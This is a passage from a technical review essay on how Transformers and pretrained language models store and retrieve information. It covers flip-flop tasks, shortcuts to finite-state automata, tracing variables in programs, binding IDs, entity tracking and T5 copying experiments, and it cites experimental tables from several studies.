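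Liu and colleagues proved that a Transformer with two layers can solve the task. In a slightly simplified version of their proof, the first layer marks every bit that comes directly after a w. The second layer then gives token *j*, in a string of *T* tokens, the score

$$s_j = c\,\left(m_j + \frac{j}{T}\right)$$

where *m* is 1 for a marked bit and 0 for any other token, and *c* is a constant. A mark counts for as much as the whole length of the string, so a marked bit always beats an unmarked one, and the latest marked bit beats the others. The example has 15 tokens. The 1 at position 2 scores 1.13*c*, the 0 at position 10 scores 1.67*c*, and no unmarked token scores more than *c*. The layer therefore copies the 0.

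This works only if *c* is large. In a string of 512 tokens, two consecutive writes are two positions apart, so their scores differ by 2*c*/512. If *c* is 100, the older bit gets 68% as much weight as the newer one, and the network blends the two bits. If *c* is 1,500, the older bit gets 0.3% as much weight.

The balance between mark and position also matters. If training makes a mark worth only half the length of the string, a written bit more than 256 tokens back scores less than the latest ignored bit, and the network copies the wrong one. Giving position less weight would fix this, but it would also make writes in quick succession harder to tell apart.

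Liu and colleagues proved a related result for a one-layer network whose position code is the token's number. The network can work at every length only if one particular product of its learned weights is exactly zero. If the product is positive, the latest token eventually outscores a distant write, and if it is negative, an old write eventually outscores a new one. They saw something similar when they gave a network trained on strings of 500 tokens a string of 834 with only two writes. At early positions its attention went to the latest write, but at late positions it drifted to recent tokens that contained nothing useful.

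Attention also gets diluted as the text grows, as in the limit that Qiao and colleagues calculated. But dilution alone need not cause an error, because the written bit can determine the answer with only a small share of the weight if the ignored bits add nothing to the weighted sum.

### 10,625 Transformers and a small LSTM

Liu and colleagues trained their networks on strings of 512 tokens, in which about 80% of the instructions were ignores, 10% writes and 10% reads. They tested the networks on new strings of the same kind, on sparse strings with 98% ignores, and on dense strings with only 10% ignores. A Transformer's entire training included over four million reads, but only about 50 of them came after 50 or more ignores in a row. In the sparse test, about 30% of the reads came after runs that long.

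The team trained Transformers of 64 sizes, from 46,000 to 101 million weights. They then chose one with six layers and 19 million weights as a baseline, trained it 500 times from different random starts, and tried changes to its design and training. In all, they trained 10,625 Transformers.

Apart from a few runs that had not converged, the networks made no mistakes on ordinary strings, but most made some on the sparse and dense ones. The error rate varied greatly between runs that differed only in their random start, and even between moments in the same run. The Transformers got most of the long gaps right and some of the short ones wrong, so a reliance on the last few tokens, which would cause failures on long gaps, can't fully explain their errors.

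An LSTM with one layer and 133,000 weights, trained on a twentieth as much data, made no mistakes on either kind of unusual string in any of 100 runs. This is less surprising because an LSTM's cells keep their content by default, so the network only had to learn to open its gates for a write and shut them for an ignore.

Liu and colleagues tried many ways to reduce the Transformers' errors:

| Change | Effect on errors |
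|---|---|
| Adding sparse and dense strings to the training data | Far fewer of both kinds, and none at all in 6 of 25 runs |
| More training on the usual strings | Fewer on sparse strings, more on dense ones |
| Larger or smaller network | No consistent effect |
| Randomly blanking half of the input vectors' numbers in training (dropout) | About 100 times fewer on sparse strings |
| Rewarding sharply focused attention in training | About 10 times fewer |
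| Fixed position codes in place of learned ones | Fewer on dense strings, no clear benefit on sparse ones |
| More symbols than just 0 and 1 | Errors remained, and mostly became more frequent |

They found it extremely difficult to improve on both sparse and dense strings at once, as one would expect if a preference for recent tokens helps with one and hurts with the other. Sharper attention also caused new errors, because a network could focus entirely on the wrong write.

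The result with added strings shows that training can find good weights when the examples require them. But a Transformer apparently needs to be trained on long gaps to handle them, while the LSTM does not.

*PaTH Attention* (2025) introduces a position code that depends on the tokens between two positions as well as the distance between them. Each new token *t* can change the key of every earlier token *i*:

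$$k_i \leftarrow (I - \beta_t\, w_t w_t^{\top})\, k_i$$

The identity matrix *I* leaves the key unchanged, and the second term removes part of the key's component in the direction *w<sub>t</sub>*. Both *w<sub>t</sub>* and the strength *β<sub>t</sub>* depend on the new token. If *β<sub>t</sub>* is 1, the key loses that whole component. A write could therefore make all earlier writes impossible to find. The old values would remain, but this is closer to overwriting than anything in a standard Transformer.

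With this code, a one-layer Transformer made no errors on ordinary strings and about one in a million on sparse ones. With RoPE, the position code in most current language models, the same network got 6.9% of ordinary reads and 40.3% of sparse reads wrong. Guessing would get 50% wrong. These networks were much smaller than Liu's baseline, so RoPE's poor scores are weak evidence about larger models.

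### Shortcuts to automata

In an earlier paper, *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022), the same researchers asked how a Transformer with a few layers can follow a long chain of changes. They studied finite-state machines, or automata, whose next state depends only on the current state and the next symbol:

$$q_t = \delta(q_{t-1}, \sigma_t)$$

A recurrent network can apply this rule once per symbol. A Transformer that did the same would need one layer per symbol, or 100 layers for a string of 100 symbols. A shortcut, in this paper's sense, gives exactly the right states with far fewer layers. Elsewhere, the word means a rule that merely happens to work on the training data.

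The flip-flop shows how this is possible. Each instruction does one of three things to the stored bit: "set to 1", "set to 0" or "keep". A pair of instructions amounts to the later one, unless that is "keep", in which case it amounts to the earlier one. A network can therefore combine eight instructions in three rounds:

| Round | Instructions |
|---|---|
| Start | set to 1, keep, keep, set to 0, keep, keep, keep, keep |
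| 1 | set to 1, set to 0, keep, keep |
| 2 | set to 0, keep |
| 3 | set to 0 |

The final bit is 0, and the network never had to compute the bit's value after the third or fifth instruction. Seven rounds are enough for 100 instructions. Liu's group proved that a Transformer can imitate any finite-state machine in a similar way, with a number of layers that grows only logarithmically with the string's length.

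Many machines need only a fixed number of layers, however long the string. To prove this, the group used a 1965 theorem by Kenneth Krohn and John Rhodes that shows how to break finite-state machines into simple parts. For the machines in question, these parts are counters that wrap around, like a clock, and memory units like the flip-flop. One layer can handle either kind. A network that reliably learned flip-flops would have the main component needed for many other machines.

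The group then trained Transformers with 1 to 16 layers to simulate 19 machines, using strings of 100 symbols. For every machine, the best of 20 runs got more than 99% right on new strings. The networks cannot have memorized the answers, because they saw at most a million of the 2<sup>100</sup> or more possible strings.

But the solutions were fragile. To tell whether a string has an even number of 1s, a network can count all the 1s at once through attention and then check whether the total is even. In random strings of 100 bits, the total is almost always between 35 and 65, so training hardly covers other totals. Accuracy did fall when the researchers changed the proportion of 1s or used longer strings. An LSTM remained perfect in both cases. Transformers did too once the researchers had them write down the state after every symbol and favour recent tokens, which amounts to working step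 by step.

*Tasklets* (Zuhri, Nwadike and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 network designs on 16 small tasks, including a flip-flop task with more than two symbols. Most designs learned the group of tasks that includes the flip-flop. On two harder tasks, keeping a running total that wraps around at 10 and combining a series of rearrangements, the attention-based designs scored close to zero, while LSTMs and similar networks did much better. Attention can find the flip-flop answer in the input, but the network has to compute a running total. The networks had at most 200,000 weights, and an answer on the harder tasks counted only if all 128 positions were right, which may explain why the attention-based designs did so much worse than those in the 2022 experiments. The flip-flop test used the same kind of string as the training, so it did not check for errors on unusual gaps.

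### A memory, or only its answers?

It is debatable whether a network that uses a shortcut simulates a memory. It may just produce the answers a memory would give.

The argument for calling an exact shortcut a simulation is that it gives the right state for every string up to the length it covers. Its inputs and outputs alone could not distinguish it from a machine that works step by step. Some databases also append every change to a log and look up the latest entry, and they are still considered to store data.

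The case against is that no part of such a network keeps the bit up to date. The network may keep all 512 tokens of a string to determine a single bit. *The UNDO Flip-Flop* (2026) describes the original task as one that requires each write to replace the previous state permanently, which a standard Transformer does not do. It also proposes a version in which a later instruction can restore an earlier state. A one-bit memory cannot do this because each write erases the old bit, but a network that searches a record of the string still has that information. So the two kinds of system differ in what they could learn to do next, even when they give the same answers.

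The case for simulation seems stronger for an exact shortcut, at least if a simulation only has to behave like a memory. The Transformers that Liu's group trained mostly do not meet even this standard, since a one-bit memory would not fail when a gap is unusually long. It is also unclear how they found their answers. In small networks trained for sharp attention, the weight went to the latest write, as in the ideal solution. In a larger network without that training, a wrong token sometimes got more weight than the right one although the answer was correct. The right token still contributed more to the result, because a token's contribution depends on the size of its value as well as its weight. To settle the question, researchers would need to change one written bit inside the network and see which later answers change.

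### Executing programs step by step

Sun (2025), in *An empirical study on the limitation of Transformers in program trace generation*, gave Transformers a longer task made of very easy steps. The model reads a short Python program and its input, then writes a trace that lists each line in the order the program runs it, with the new value of any variable the line changes. The steps are little more than adding or subtracting 1, checking whether two values are equal, and adding or removing a list item. The model writes down every value, so the text serves as its memory. But to carry out "x = x + 1", it still has to find the right line in the program and the latest value of x in the trace, much as in the flip-flop task.

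The Transformers had about 154 million weights and trained on programs of 5 to 40 lines, with up to 103 steps, 10 variables, and lists of 5 to 10 numbers. The tests changed one of these at a time but kept the text within the length used in training. A trace counted as correct only if every step was right. Sun compared ten designs, training each one ten times. The table gives the average percentage of correct traces for six of them.

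| Design | Similar to training | Longer lists | More variables | 121–142 steps | 172–300 steps | 41–60 lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No position code | 99.0 | 90.3 | 94.1 | 91.6 | 14.2 | 46.5 |
| RoPE | 92.6 | 65.5 | 92.9 | 78.5 | 3.9 | 40.8 |
| ALiBi | 96.8 | 86.2 | 92.1 | 93.1 | 39.5 | 50.8 |
| NaPE | 98.3 | 93.4 | 98.4 | 97.9 | 93.5 | 57.4 |
| PaTH | 99.2 | 89.7 | 90.7 | 88.8 | 30.9 | 52.0 |
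| No position code, plus Canon | 100 | 58.0 | 98.4 | 95.3 | 35.3 | 64.8 |

Adding variables did little harm to these six designs. Much longer traces made every design except NaPE fail, and longer programs caused problems for all six.

Without a position code, accuracy fell from 91.6% to 14.2% when the traces became roughly twice as long. A longer trace gives a model more chances to make a mistake, but if the chance of an error at each step had stayed the same, accuracy would still have been above 80%. The models therefore got worse at the individual steps, although the steps were no harder.

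NaPE did best on average. It builds on ALiBi, which lowers a token's match score in proportion to its distance. A Transformer layer runs several attention operations, called heads, in parallel. NaPE uses ALiBi in half of them and no position code in the others. Perhaps the ALiBi heads, which favour recent tokens, find the latest value of a variable, while the others attend to the program at the start of the text. That would avoid the trade-off seen in Liu's networks, but this is a guess, because Sun measured only accuracy.

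PaTH, which was nearly perfect on the flip-flop task, got only 30.9% of the longest traces right. Canon, which mixes each token with the few before it, did best on longer programs but badly on longer lists. Sun shifted the line numbers at random in about half of the training examples, so training included numbers above 40, and unfamiliar line numbers do not explain the difficulty with longer programs. Without this shift, no model got any of the longer programs right.

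### Larger models and old values

Liu and colleagues also tried the flip-flop task on language models already trained on ordinary text. "Alice turns the light on" was a write and "Bob eats a banana" was an ignore. Of five models with 117 million to 20 billion weights, the larger ones generally did better, but all of them got worse as the text got longer. In May 2023, GPT-4 handled strings of up to 400 tokens after an explanation of the rules, but made mistakes at 1,000.

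Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, tested models with 0.6 billion to more than 600 billion weights. Each model read a stream of updates to 46 keys, such as "visual art: Pollock" and later "visual art: Basquiat", and had to give the latest value of each. Each doubling of the number of updates lowered accuracy by about the same number of percentage points, and by less in larger models. At 400 updates per key, the largest models still did fairly well, while all but one of the models in the next largest group scored zero. Accuracy fell in the same way when Wang and Sun kept the text the same length. Telling the models to forget the earlier updates hardly helped.

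Most of the wrong answers were earlier values of the same key. *When Context Changes* (2026) found a stronger pattern in a test with variables, where 331 of 333 wrong answers were old values of the right variable. Models with around 70 billion weights, and OpenAI's GPT-4o, still made mistakes when a variable changed 64 times and they had to answer directly. They made no mistakes on texts of the same length (320 lines) in which no variable changed.

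A memory that overwrites has no old value left to return, so these errors suggest that large models also search a record of all the writes and sometimes retrieve the wrong one. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and current models are much more capable, so these tests do not show how often the best models now make this mistake.

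## Short programs with variables: a Transformer that learns its own memory

The flip-flop task has only one variable, so a network does not have to work out which stored value a question is about. Wu and colleagues trained a Transformer on programs with many variables, where it has to look values up by name. The network had no memory matrix, stack or tape, and it had not been trained on text or code beforehand. Their result is the most direct evidence so far that training alone can produce something like an addressable memory.

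### The task

Each program has 17 lines. The first 16 each give a letter a value, which is either a digit or another letter that already has one. The last line asks for the value of one letter. A shortened example looks like this:

```
b = 8
k = 2
q = b
m = k
z = q
n = q
#z:
```

Finding z means going back to q, then to b, and then to 8, which is a chain of three assignments. The chains in the experiment had one to four assignments, in equal proportions. The other lines in this program are distractors. The variables k and m form a separate chain that ends in 2, and n branches off the chain that leads to z.

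In early versions of the task, the distractor chains were so short that models could do well by giving the value at the end of the longest chain. Wu's group therefore made the program generator choose which chain to extend with a probability proportional to the cube of the chain's length, so a chain of three was 27 times as likely to grow as a chain of one. Most programs then contained several long chains, only one of which led to the answer.

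The Transformer had 12 layers with 8 attention heads each, a residual stream of 512 numbers at every position, and 37.8 million weights. It was trained on 450,000 programs, and the final test used 49,000 others.

### Three phases of learning

For the first 800 training steps, the network got about 12% of its answers right, because it had learned only that the answer is a digit. Accuracy then jumped to 56% when the network learned a shortcut, which was to give the number on line 1 or line 2. It was right more than 90% of the time when the answer was on line 1, and about 65% of the time when it was on line 2. The shortcut worked best for long chains, which tend to start near the top of the program. After step 14,000, accuracy began to rise sharply again, reaching 99% and ending above 99.9%.

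Five more runs from different random starts went through the same phases. In another run, the researchers left 10% of the possible letter-digit pairs out of the training programs. The network did just as well on programs that contained those pairs, so it had not simply learned a list of pairs. This test is easier than Marcus's, though, because every letter and digit appeared in training.

### Following the 8 through the network

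To find out how the network got its answers, Wu and colleagues copied each program and changed only the number at the start of the chain, for example from "b = 8" to "b = 3". They then ran the network on the original program, replacing one vector at a time with the matching vector from its run on the copy. If the answer changed from 8 to 3, that vector was carrying the value.

Repeating this for every position and layer gives a map of where the value is. For the program above, the map would look roughly like this:

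| Layer | Position that carries the value |
|---|---|
| Up to 6 | the 8 in "b = 8" |
| 7 to 8 | the b in "q = b" |
| 8 to 9 | the q in "z = q" |
| 10 | the z in "#z:" |
| After 11 | the colon, where the network gives its answer |

The value moves down the program one assignment at a time. The network processes "q = b" by copying b's value to q's line, as a computer copies the value of one variable into another.

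The researchers then replaced the output of one attention head at a time. Head 5 in layer 6 contributed most to the first step. Three heads, in layers 7, 8 and 9, contributed most to the second and third steps, and three in layer 11 brought the value to the colon. The layer 8 head contributed to both the second and third steps, so the network seems to use the same kind of lookup at different points in a chain.

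A lookup by name needs both a name and a value. The vector at the b in "q = b" can hold both, because q comes earlier on the same line and attention can copy it forward. Wu's group searched these vectors for the directions that best predicted each, and found 10 for the value, which is a digit, and 26 for the name of the variable on the left. Swapping only the value directions between two programs succeeded 92% of the time, and swapping only the name directions succeeded 87% of the time. They do not specify which answer counted as a success when they changed a name. Still, the result is good evidence that the network keeps a variable's name and value in separate parts of the same vector, and that both affect the answer.

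This is content-based addressing, with the variable's name as the cue. The network learned where to put the names and values, how to look them up using several heads, and when to use the lookup. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes a simpler version of the same method in a network trained to keep most of its weights at zero. The network had to remember whether a variable called "current" was a set or a string. One head copied the name "current" to the position of its value, and a later head searched for that name and fetched the value. *Assign and Add* (2026) also describes a small Transformer in which one layer attaches each variable's name to its number and the next layer matches the names.

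### How much of a memory it is

Gallistel and King would ask whether the network can change what it has stored. Wu and colleagues do not say whether a letter can receive a second value, and they report no test of overwriting. Their definition of a chain gives each variable one assignment, and no variable in their examples gets a second. Their longest programs had 25 assignments, just under the 26 letters available, which also suggests that they used each letter only once. If so, the network learned a memory in which it can write to each address once. We don't know what it would do if "x = 7" came after "x = 3" in the four-line program at the start. Two lines would then match the name x, and the network would need some way to use the later one, which is the part of the flip-flop task that Transformers get wrong.

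Wu's group trained the network only on programs with 16 assignments, then tested it on programs with 2 to 25. It remained accurate at every length if the answer was on line 2 or later. If the answer was on line 1, accuracy fell sharply in programs with fewer than 14 assignments or more than 17.

The cause is the old shortcut. When the answer is on line 1 of a program with a chain of two or more, the network copies the number to the final colon in the first layer. It uses the slower method only when the shortcut would give the wrong answer. The shortcut remained after training because it worked on the training programs, but it depended on their fixed length. The 99.9% accuracy therefore did not show that the network used two methods, only one of which generalizes. A test that pooled all the answers would have made the general method look less reliable than it is.

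The group also tried chains of up to 13 assignments, though the longest in training had four. Accuracy stayed high when the answer was not on the first two lines. However, if these programs also had 16 assignments, a chain of 13 that starts on line 3 leaves room for only one distractor after that line, so the network could usually get the answer by giving the last number in the program. The lookup in layers 6 to 9 also has too few layers to follow 13 steps one at a time, so the network must be handling the longest chains in some other way.

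The one-step-at-a-time account has good support for chains of two or three, but not for chains of four. When Wu and colleagues followed the value through chains of four, the signal disappeared after the second assignment. They attribute this to the difficulty of tracking long chains, but the network got at least 99.6% of these chains right, since they made up a quarter of the test and overall accuracy was above 99.9%. More likely, the value travels by several routes at once, and replacing one vector at a time leaves the other routes intact.

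The team also tested whether the network keeps a complete list of variables and their values. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read this list from the vector at the end of each line. The best probe got the whole list right only 8.9% of the time and single values right 31% of the time. The team concludes that the network tracks only the variables that matter for the question.

This can't be quite right, because the question comes last. No position can read from later ones, so the vectors on the first 16 lines are the same whichever variable the question is about. If the network puts 8 on the line "z = q" when the question is about z, it also does so when the question is about n. It therefore has to work out values it may not be asked for. The probes show only that no single vector holds the whole list, and a network that stores each value on its own line does not need such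 a vector.

### Why the shortcut comes first, and whether attention is necessary

Zhao and Du (2026), in *Syntax vs. Semantics*, offer an explanation for the delay before a network learns to look up variables. Suppose a head gives nearly all its attention to the wrong token. The signal that would raise the score *s* of the right token is proportional to the attention *A* that this token already gets:

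$$\left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_{\text{right}}}\right| \propto A_{\text{right}} \approx e^{-(s_{\text{wrong}} - s_{\text{right}})}$$

*L* is the error that training reduces. If the wrong token scores 10 points higher than the right one, the right one gets about 1/22,000 of the attention, and the signal shrinks accordingly. The head learns almost nothing about the right token until its preference for the wrong one weakens, and then it learns quickly. Zhao and Du saw this in a small Transformer trained on simple code. Its attention stayed on symbols such as "=" and ";" at first, and its accuracy rose rapidly once its attention moved to the variables. Wu's network relied on early numbers instead of punctuation, but the formula applies to any wrong token that takes most of the attention.

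Li and Webb (2026) found in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* that how long this takes depends heavily on the training data. Webb had earlier built the network with separate columns for keys and values that could learn a rule from as few as two characters. This time, Li and Webb trained networks from scratch, without that built-in structure, to complete patterns such as ABA and ABB. The network receives one example made of arbitrary symbols and the first two symbols of another, and has to supply the third.

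To test whether a network was using the roles A and B, they calculated the average difference between its activity on the two patterns and added it at the position that distinguishes the patterns. If the network represents the roles separately from the symbols, it should now follow the other pattern, and the flip rate is how often it does.

| Training data | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| 200 different examples | about 0% |
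| 100,000 different examples | 100% |
| 100 symbols, 2 patterns | 5% |
| 100 symbols, 10 patterns | 95% |
| 500 or more symbols, 2 patterns | close to 100% |

The networks trained on 100 symbols and two patterns still answered new problems correctly, so Li and Webb could not have detected the difference by measuring accuracy alone. When they kept training these networks long after accuracy was high, the flip rate rose sharply. Wu's experiment showed the same order of events.

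They also tried a task closer to a memory. The input names two people and an attribute for each, as in "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", and the network has to answer "tall". Training used arbitrary symbols, in new pairs each time. The flip rate was 23% with a vocabulary of only 5 symbols and at or near 100% with larger vocabularies.

A plain network with no attention also reached 100% on both tasks. It received all the symbols at once and took about twice as many training steps as the Transformer on the pattern task. Li and Webb conclude that varied data matter more than the network's design. That seems right for these tasks, but the tasks are very small. The inputs have five symbols in fixed places, and the plain network has separate weights for each place, so it could not handle a longer list. Li and Webb also do not know how the plain network represents the roles. The result weakens the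 claim that only a special design can separate a role from whatever fills it, but it doesn't show that a network without attention could learn a memory with many addresses.

### How pretrained language models find a stored fact

Language models learn from ordinary text and aren't trained specifically to look up variables, but they still have to connect names with facts. Feng and Steinhardt (2023) studied this in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* using pairs of sentences such as "Alice lives in the capital city of France" and "Bob lives in the capital city of Thailand". To answer where Bob lives, a model has to connect him with Thailand rather than France.

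They proposed that the model gives each pair an abstract marker, which they call a binding ID, and adds it to the vectors of both members:

$$\text{vector for France} = f(\text{France}) + b_1, \qquad \text{vector for Thailand} = f(\text{Thailand}) + b_2$$

Alice's vector gets a marker that matches *b*<sub>1</sub>, and Bob's gets one that matches *b*<sub>2</sub>. To answer a question about Bob, the model looks for the country with the matching marker. If this is right, swapping the markers on the two countries should make the model answer Bangkok for Alice and Paris for Bob. Swapping the markers on the people as well should restore the original answers. Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the markers by averaging over 500 examples, and tested these predictions on the 30-billion-weight version of LLaMA, Meta's family of language models. The table gives the share of answers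 that agreed with the original text.

| Markers exchanged | Questions about the first person | Questions about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| On the countries | 0% | 3% |
| On the people | 0% | 1% |
| On both | 97% | 99% |

Adding random vectors of the same size had no effect. Changing the positions that the model assigned to the words also made little difference, so the model was not just matching the first name with the first country in the text. Markers taken from other tasks often worked too. On lists of three pairs, where guessing would give 33% accuracy, markers from a task about fruit gave 80%, but those from a task with short biographies gave only 47%. The method became more reliable in larger models, but Feng and Steinhardt also found a question-answering task in which the model bound facts directly, without such markers.

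These markers work much like addresses, since they lead to a value whatever the value is. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) found that they largely encode the order in which the pairs appear in the text. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) found a similar mechanism in the 7-billion-weight LLaMA. The model was given a list of what was in each of seven boxes and had to name the object in one of them. A circuit of 72 attention heads, working alone, was as accurate as the whole model, at 66%, while guessing would score 14%. The heads pass along the position of the right box in the text, and the last group of heads uses it to fetch the object. Further training on arithmetic raised the model's accuracy to 82%, mainly by improving this circuit.

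The clearest evidence of an address comes from *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*. In one of its stories, a first character fills a container with beer and a second fills another with coffee, and the right answer is coffee. The researchers also ran the 70-billion-weight Llama 3 on a story with different drinks, where the answer was tea, the first drink mentioned. They then copied the vector at the last position from this story into the original run. When they copied it after layer 56, the model answered tea, so the vector encoded the drink itself by then. When they copied it between layers 34 and 52, the model answered beer, which was the right answer to neither story. The vector in those layers must have encoded something like "the first drink", which the model then looked up in the original story. This is indirect addressing, which Gallistel considers one of the main benefits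 of having addresses.

This system works less well on longer lists. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested nine models with 2 to 72 billion weights on lists of up to 20 pairs such as "Ann loves pie". Position explained the models' behaviour well at both ends of the list, but only about 20% of it in the middle, where the models tended to confuse neighbouring pairs. To compensate, the models also used the name in the question to find its partner, as Wu's network does, and a pointer to the answer itself. A computer's memory doesn't have this problem because all its addresses are equally exact.

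### When the facts change

In most of these experiments, the facts never change, so, like Wu's programs, they don't test whether a model can overwrite what it has stored. Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, added a swap. Box R contains a rabbit, box S a sock and box T a toy. The model must then swap the contents of R and S and say what R contains.

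A model could update its record at once, so that R goes with the sock before the question arrives, or it could leave the original pairs alone and look in S when asked about R. Oh and Demberg's interventions on four models suggest that the models use the second method. Replacing the vector just after the swap instruction had a limited effect on the answers, while replacing the one at the final position had a strong effect for all three boxes. In the 9-billion-weight version of Google's Gemma 2, 38 of the 672 attention heads were enough to get 89% right. The full model got 100%, and random sets of 38 heads got 34%.

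The swap never overwrites anything. The rabbit's vector keeps its original marker, and the model works out an indirect route when it needs one. The old fact can therefore still cause mistakes. *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026) found that in all 39 models it tested, old values disrupted the recall of new ones more than new values disrupted the recall of old ones. People usually show the opposite pattern. More than 97% of the models' wrong answers contained no sign of uncertainty.

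Oh and Demberg tried only one relevant swap at a time. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, used longer series of instructions to put objects into boxes, remove them or move them. They tested the 13-billion-weight CodeLlama, which Meta trained on program code. Probes trained on the vector at the end of the question identified what was in the box it asked about with nearly 90% accuracy, but located the other objects with under 30% accuracy, against 12% for guessing. Probes also found no updated record at the instructions themselves, where it should appear if the model updated a box's contents at each line about that box. Unlike Wu's network, these models seem to work out what is in a box mostly after the question arrives.

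The model handles removal especially crudely, marking the object as removed without regard to the box. This worked on the original test because no object appeared in two boxes. Tang and colleagues predicted that this method would fail in three other situations, and tested CodeLlama and the 70-billion-weight Llama 3.1 on them. The table shows how often a model wrongly treated an object as gone.

| Situation | CodeLlama, 13 billion | Llama 3.1, 70 billion |
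|---|---|---|
| The text removes a hat from box 0, but the hat is in box 3 | 84% | 49% |
| The text removes a pill from box 0, and box 3 also contains a pill | 56% | 27% |
| The text removes a peach from one box and then puts it in another | 62% | 1% |

When the researchers erased the mark, CodeLlama gave the object again in 66% of the failures of the first kind, 73% of the second and 24% of the third. Fixing the third kind also requires putting the instructions in the right order, which erasing the mark does not do. The model has to reconstruct the order because it gathers the instructions only when the question comes, whereas a computer that carries out each line as it arrives can forget the order afterwards.

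These are open models from 2023 and 2024, and they had to answer without writing out their working. Newer results are better. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) found that models with fewer than a billion weights can keep track of people and things in stories, and that large enough models do so more accurately than people. Both models and people make more mistakes as the situation gets more complicated. These scores don't show whether a model updates a record or reconstructs it when asked.

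Language models can also learn to combine changes before they answer. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) studied models that had to follow a series of rearrangements. Some learned to combine neighbouring changes into larger ones through successive layers, much like the method that solves the flip-flop in a few rounds. Others first worked out the result's parity, meaning whether it takes an even or odd number of swaps, and then computed the rest. Tang and colleagues suspect that their own models do not track changes this way because the answer is already in the text. An instruction such as "put the watch into box 1" names the object, so a model can usually find it later without keeping a record. Models trained on ordinary text may therefore have little need to learn to update a memory.

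## Copying and reversing strings: input and output text as the memory

The language models that Tang and colleagues studied left most facts in the text and retrieved them when asked a question. Buder-Gröndahl and colleagues had proposed in 2022 that text can serve as a Transformer's memory, while the network itself is only the processor. Their evidence came from experiments with T5, a Transformer that Google introduced in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019). T5 has an encoder, which reads the whole input at once, and a decoder, which writes the output one token at a time and can attend both to the input and to what it has written so far. The version in the study has only 220 million weights, so its scores don't show what current models can do, but the argument the group based on them applies to larger models too.

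### Two criteria for a symbolic system

Buder-Gröndahl's group reduces the many reasons researchers have given for calling networks "symbolic" to two criteria. The first is having a memory separate from the processor, which Gallistel and King say neural networks lack. The second is following rules that name no particular input, such as "map any input to itself". A system can meet one criterion without the other. For example, a computer program that copies letters by looking them up in a list ("a gives a, b gives b") has a separate memory but no general rule for copying.

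The second criterion is hard to test, because success on new symbols shows that a network has a general rule only if it would have failed without one. If similarity between vectors is enough for success, the result is evidence that a network can generalize without the rule. The group judged earlier studies of Transformers inconclusive for this reason. They recommend running several rule-like tasks under the same conditions and seeing where performance diverges.

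### Four tasks and a swap of alphabets

They gave T5 four tasks with strings of up to ten letters:

- **Copy or reverse.** The input starts with the word "copy" or "reverse", and the network writes out the string accordingly, so "reverse a b" gives "b a".
- **Copy/reverse detection.** The network receives two strings and decides whether the second is a copy or a reversal of the first.
- **Palindrome detection.** It decides whether a string reads the same backwards.
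- **Repetition detection.** It decides whether any letter occurs more than once.

Only the copy-or-reverse task has a string as its output. The other three are classification tasks.

The researchers started from Google's pretrained weights and trained T5 further on 8,000 examples of each task. In the "zero-shot" design, they trained it on the letters a to j and tested it on k to t. In the "vocabulary flip", they used both halves of the alphabet in training but tied each half to one type of example, then swapped the halves for the test:

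| Task | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Copy or reverse | "copy a b" gives "a b"; "reverse k l" gives "l k" | "copy k l" gives "k l"; "reverse a b" gives "b a" |
| Palindrome detection | "a b a" gives 1; "k l m" gives 0 | "k l k" gives 1; "a b c" gives 0 |

In training, a network can do the palindrome task perfectly by looking at one letter, since any letter from a to j means "palindrome". In the test, this shortcut is wrong every time. To give T5 a hint that the letters don't matter, the researchers also ran versions in which 1% or 10% of the training examples had the halves swapped. The table shows the share of test answers T5 got right.

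| Task | Type of example | Zero-shot | Flip, no mixed examples | Flip, 1% mixed | Flip, 10% mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy or reverse | copy | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| | reverse | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Copy/reverse detection | copy | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| | reverse | 0.88 | 0.00 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Palindrome detection | palindrome | 1.00 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.90 |
| | not a palindrome | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.91 |
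| Repetition detection | repetition | 0.96 | 0.08 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| | no repetition | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.10 |

T5 did well on new letters in every task. After the flip, it still copied and reversed correctly about three times out of four, but it got almost all the classification answers wrong. About 80 mixed examples were enough to fix copy/reverse detection and about 800 to fix palindrome detection, but repetition detection never got above 0.30.

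### The network as processor

Buder-Gröndahl and colleagues explain the difference between the string task and the classification tasks by where each one can keep its information. To reverse "a b c", T5 can work like this:

| Step | Read from the input | Write to the output | Output so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | position 3 | c | c |
| 2 | position 2 | b | c b |
| 3 | position 1 | a | c b a |

At each step, attending to a position acts as a read, and producing a token acts as a write. The addressing is location-based, because where the network looks next does not depend on the letter it has just found. The decoder can also read its own earlier output by attending to it. On this account, the input and output together are a memory and the Transformer is the processor, so the system meets the architectural criterion even if the network contains no symbolic rules. The group cites proofs of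 Turing completeness to support this view, and suggests that Transformers do better with extra documents in their input partly because the text serves as memory, leaving the network less to store itself.

A classifier cannot use this method because it produces only one token, so it cannot write down an intermediate result and read it back later.

The input and output text form a limited kind of memory, because the network cannot overwrite either one. It can only read the input and add to the end of the output. The designers built in both parts of this memory and the loop that feeds each new token back into the decoder. The network had to learn from training where to look at each step.

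The proposal also doesn't fit the rule criterion well. The group says the network learns to write by mapping each token to itself, separately for every token, which is the "a gives a, b gives b" kind of rule. So T5 and its text may have the architecture of a symbolic system, which is all the group claims, even though only half of the procedure, the choice of position, is independent of the symbols.

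### Did the classifiers fail for lack of memory?

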